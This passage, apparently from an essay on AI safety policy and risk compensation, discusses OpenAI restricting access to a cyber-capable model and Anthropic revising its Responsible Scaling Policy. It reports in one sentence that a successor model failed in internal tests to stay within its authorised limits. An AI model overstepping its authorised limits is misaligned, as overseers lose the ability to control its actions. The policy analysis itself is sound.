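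OpenAI's recent decisions suggest that its threshold has some effect. In September 2026 it classified Astra as its first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities and that the public version refuses advanced requests. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. The safeguards on Astra probably allowed OpenAI to make a release that would otherwise have been hard to justify, and doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra probably led the company to hold it back.

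Anthropic's earlier policy promised to pause development if the company could not make its models adequately safe. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since February 2026, relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

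This change could reduce risk compensation while making AI more dangerous. If Anthropic would continue with or without a safeguard, adding it causes no extra exposure, and the public keeps its full benefit. But the public loses the protection of a company that would have stopped without the safeguard. A small offset from risk compensation is therefore a poor measure of a good policy, since a company can achieve one by continuing whether or not it has safeguards.
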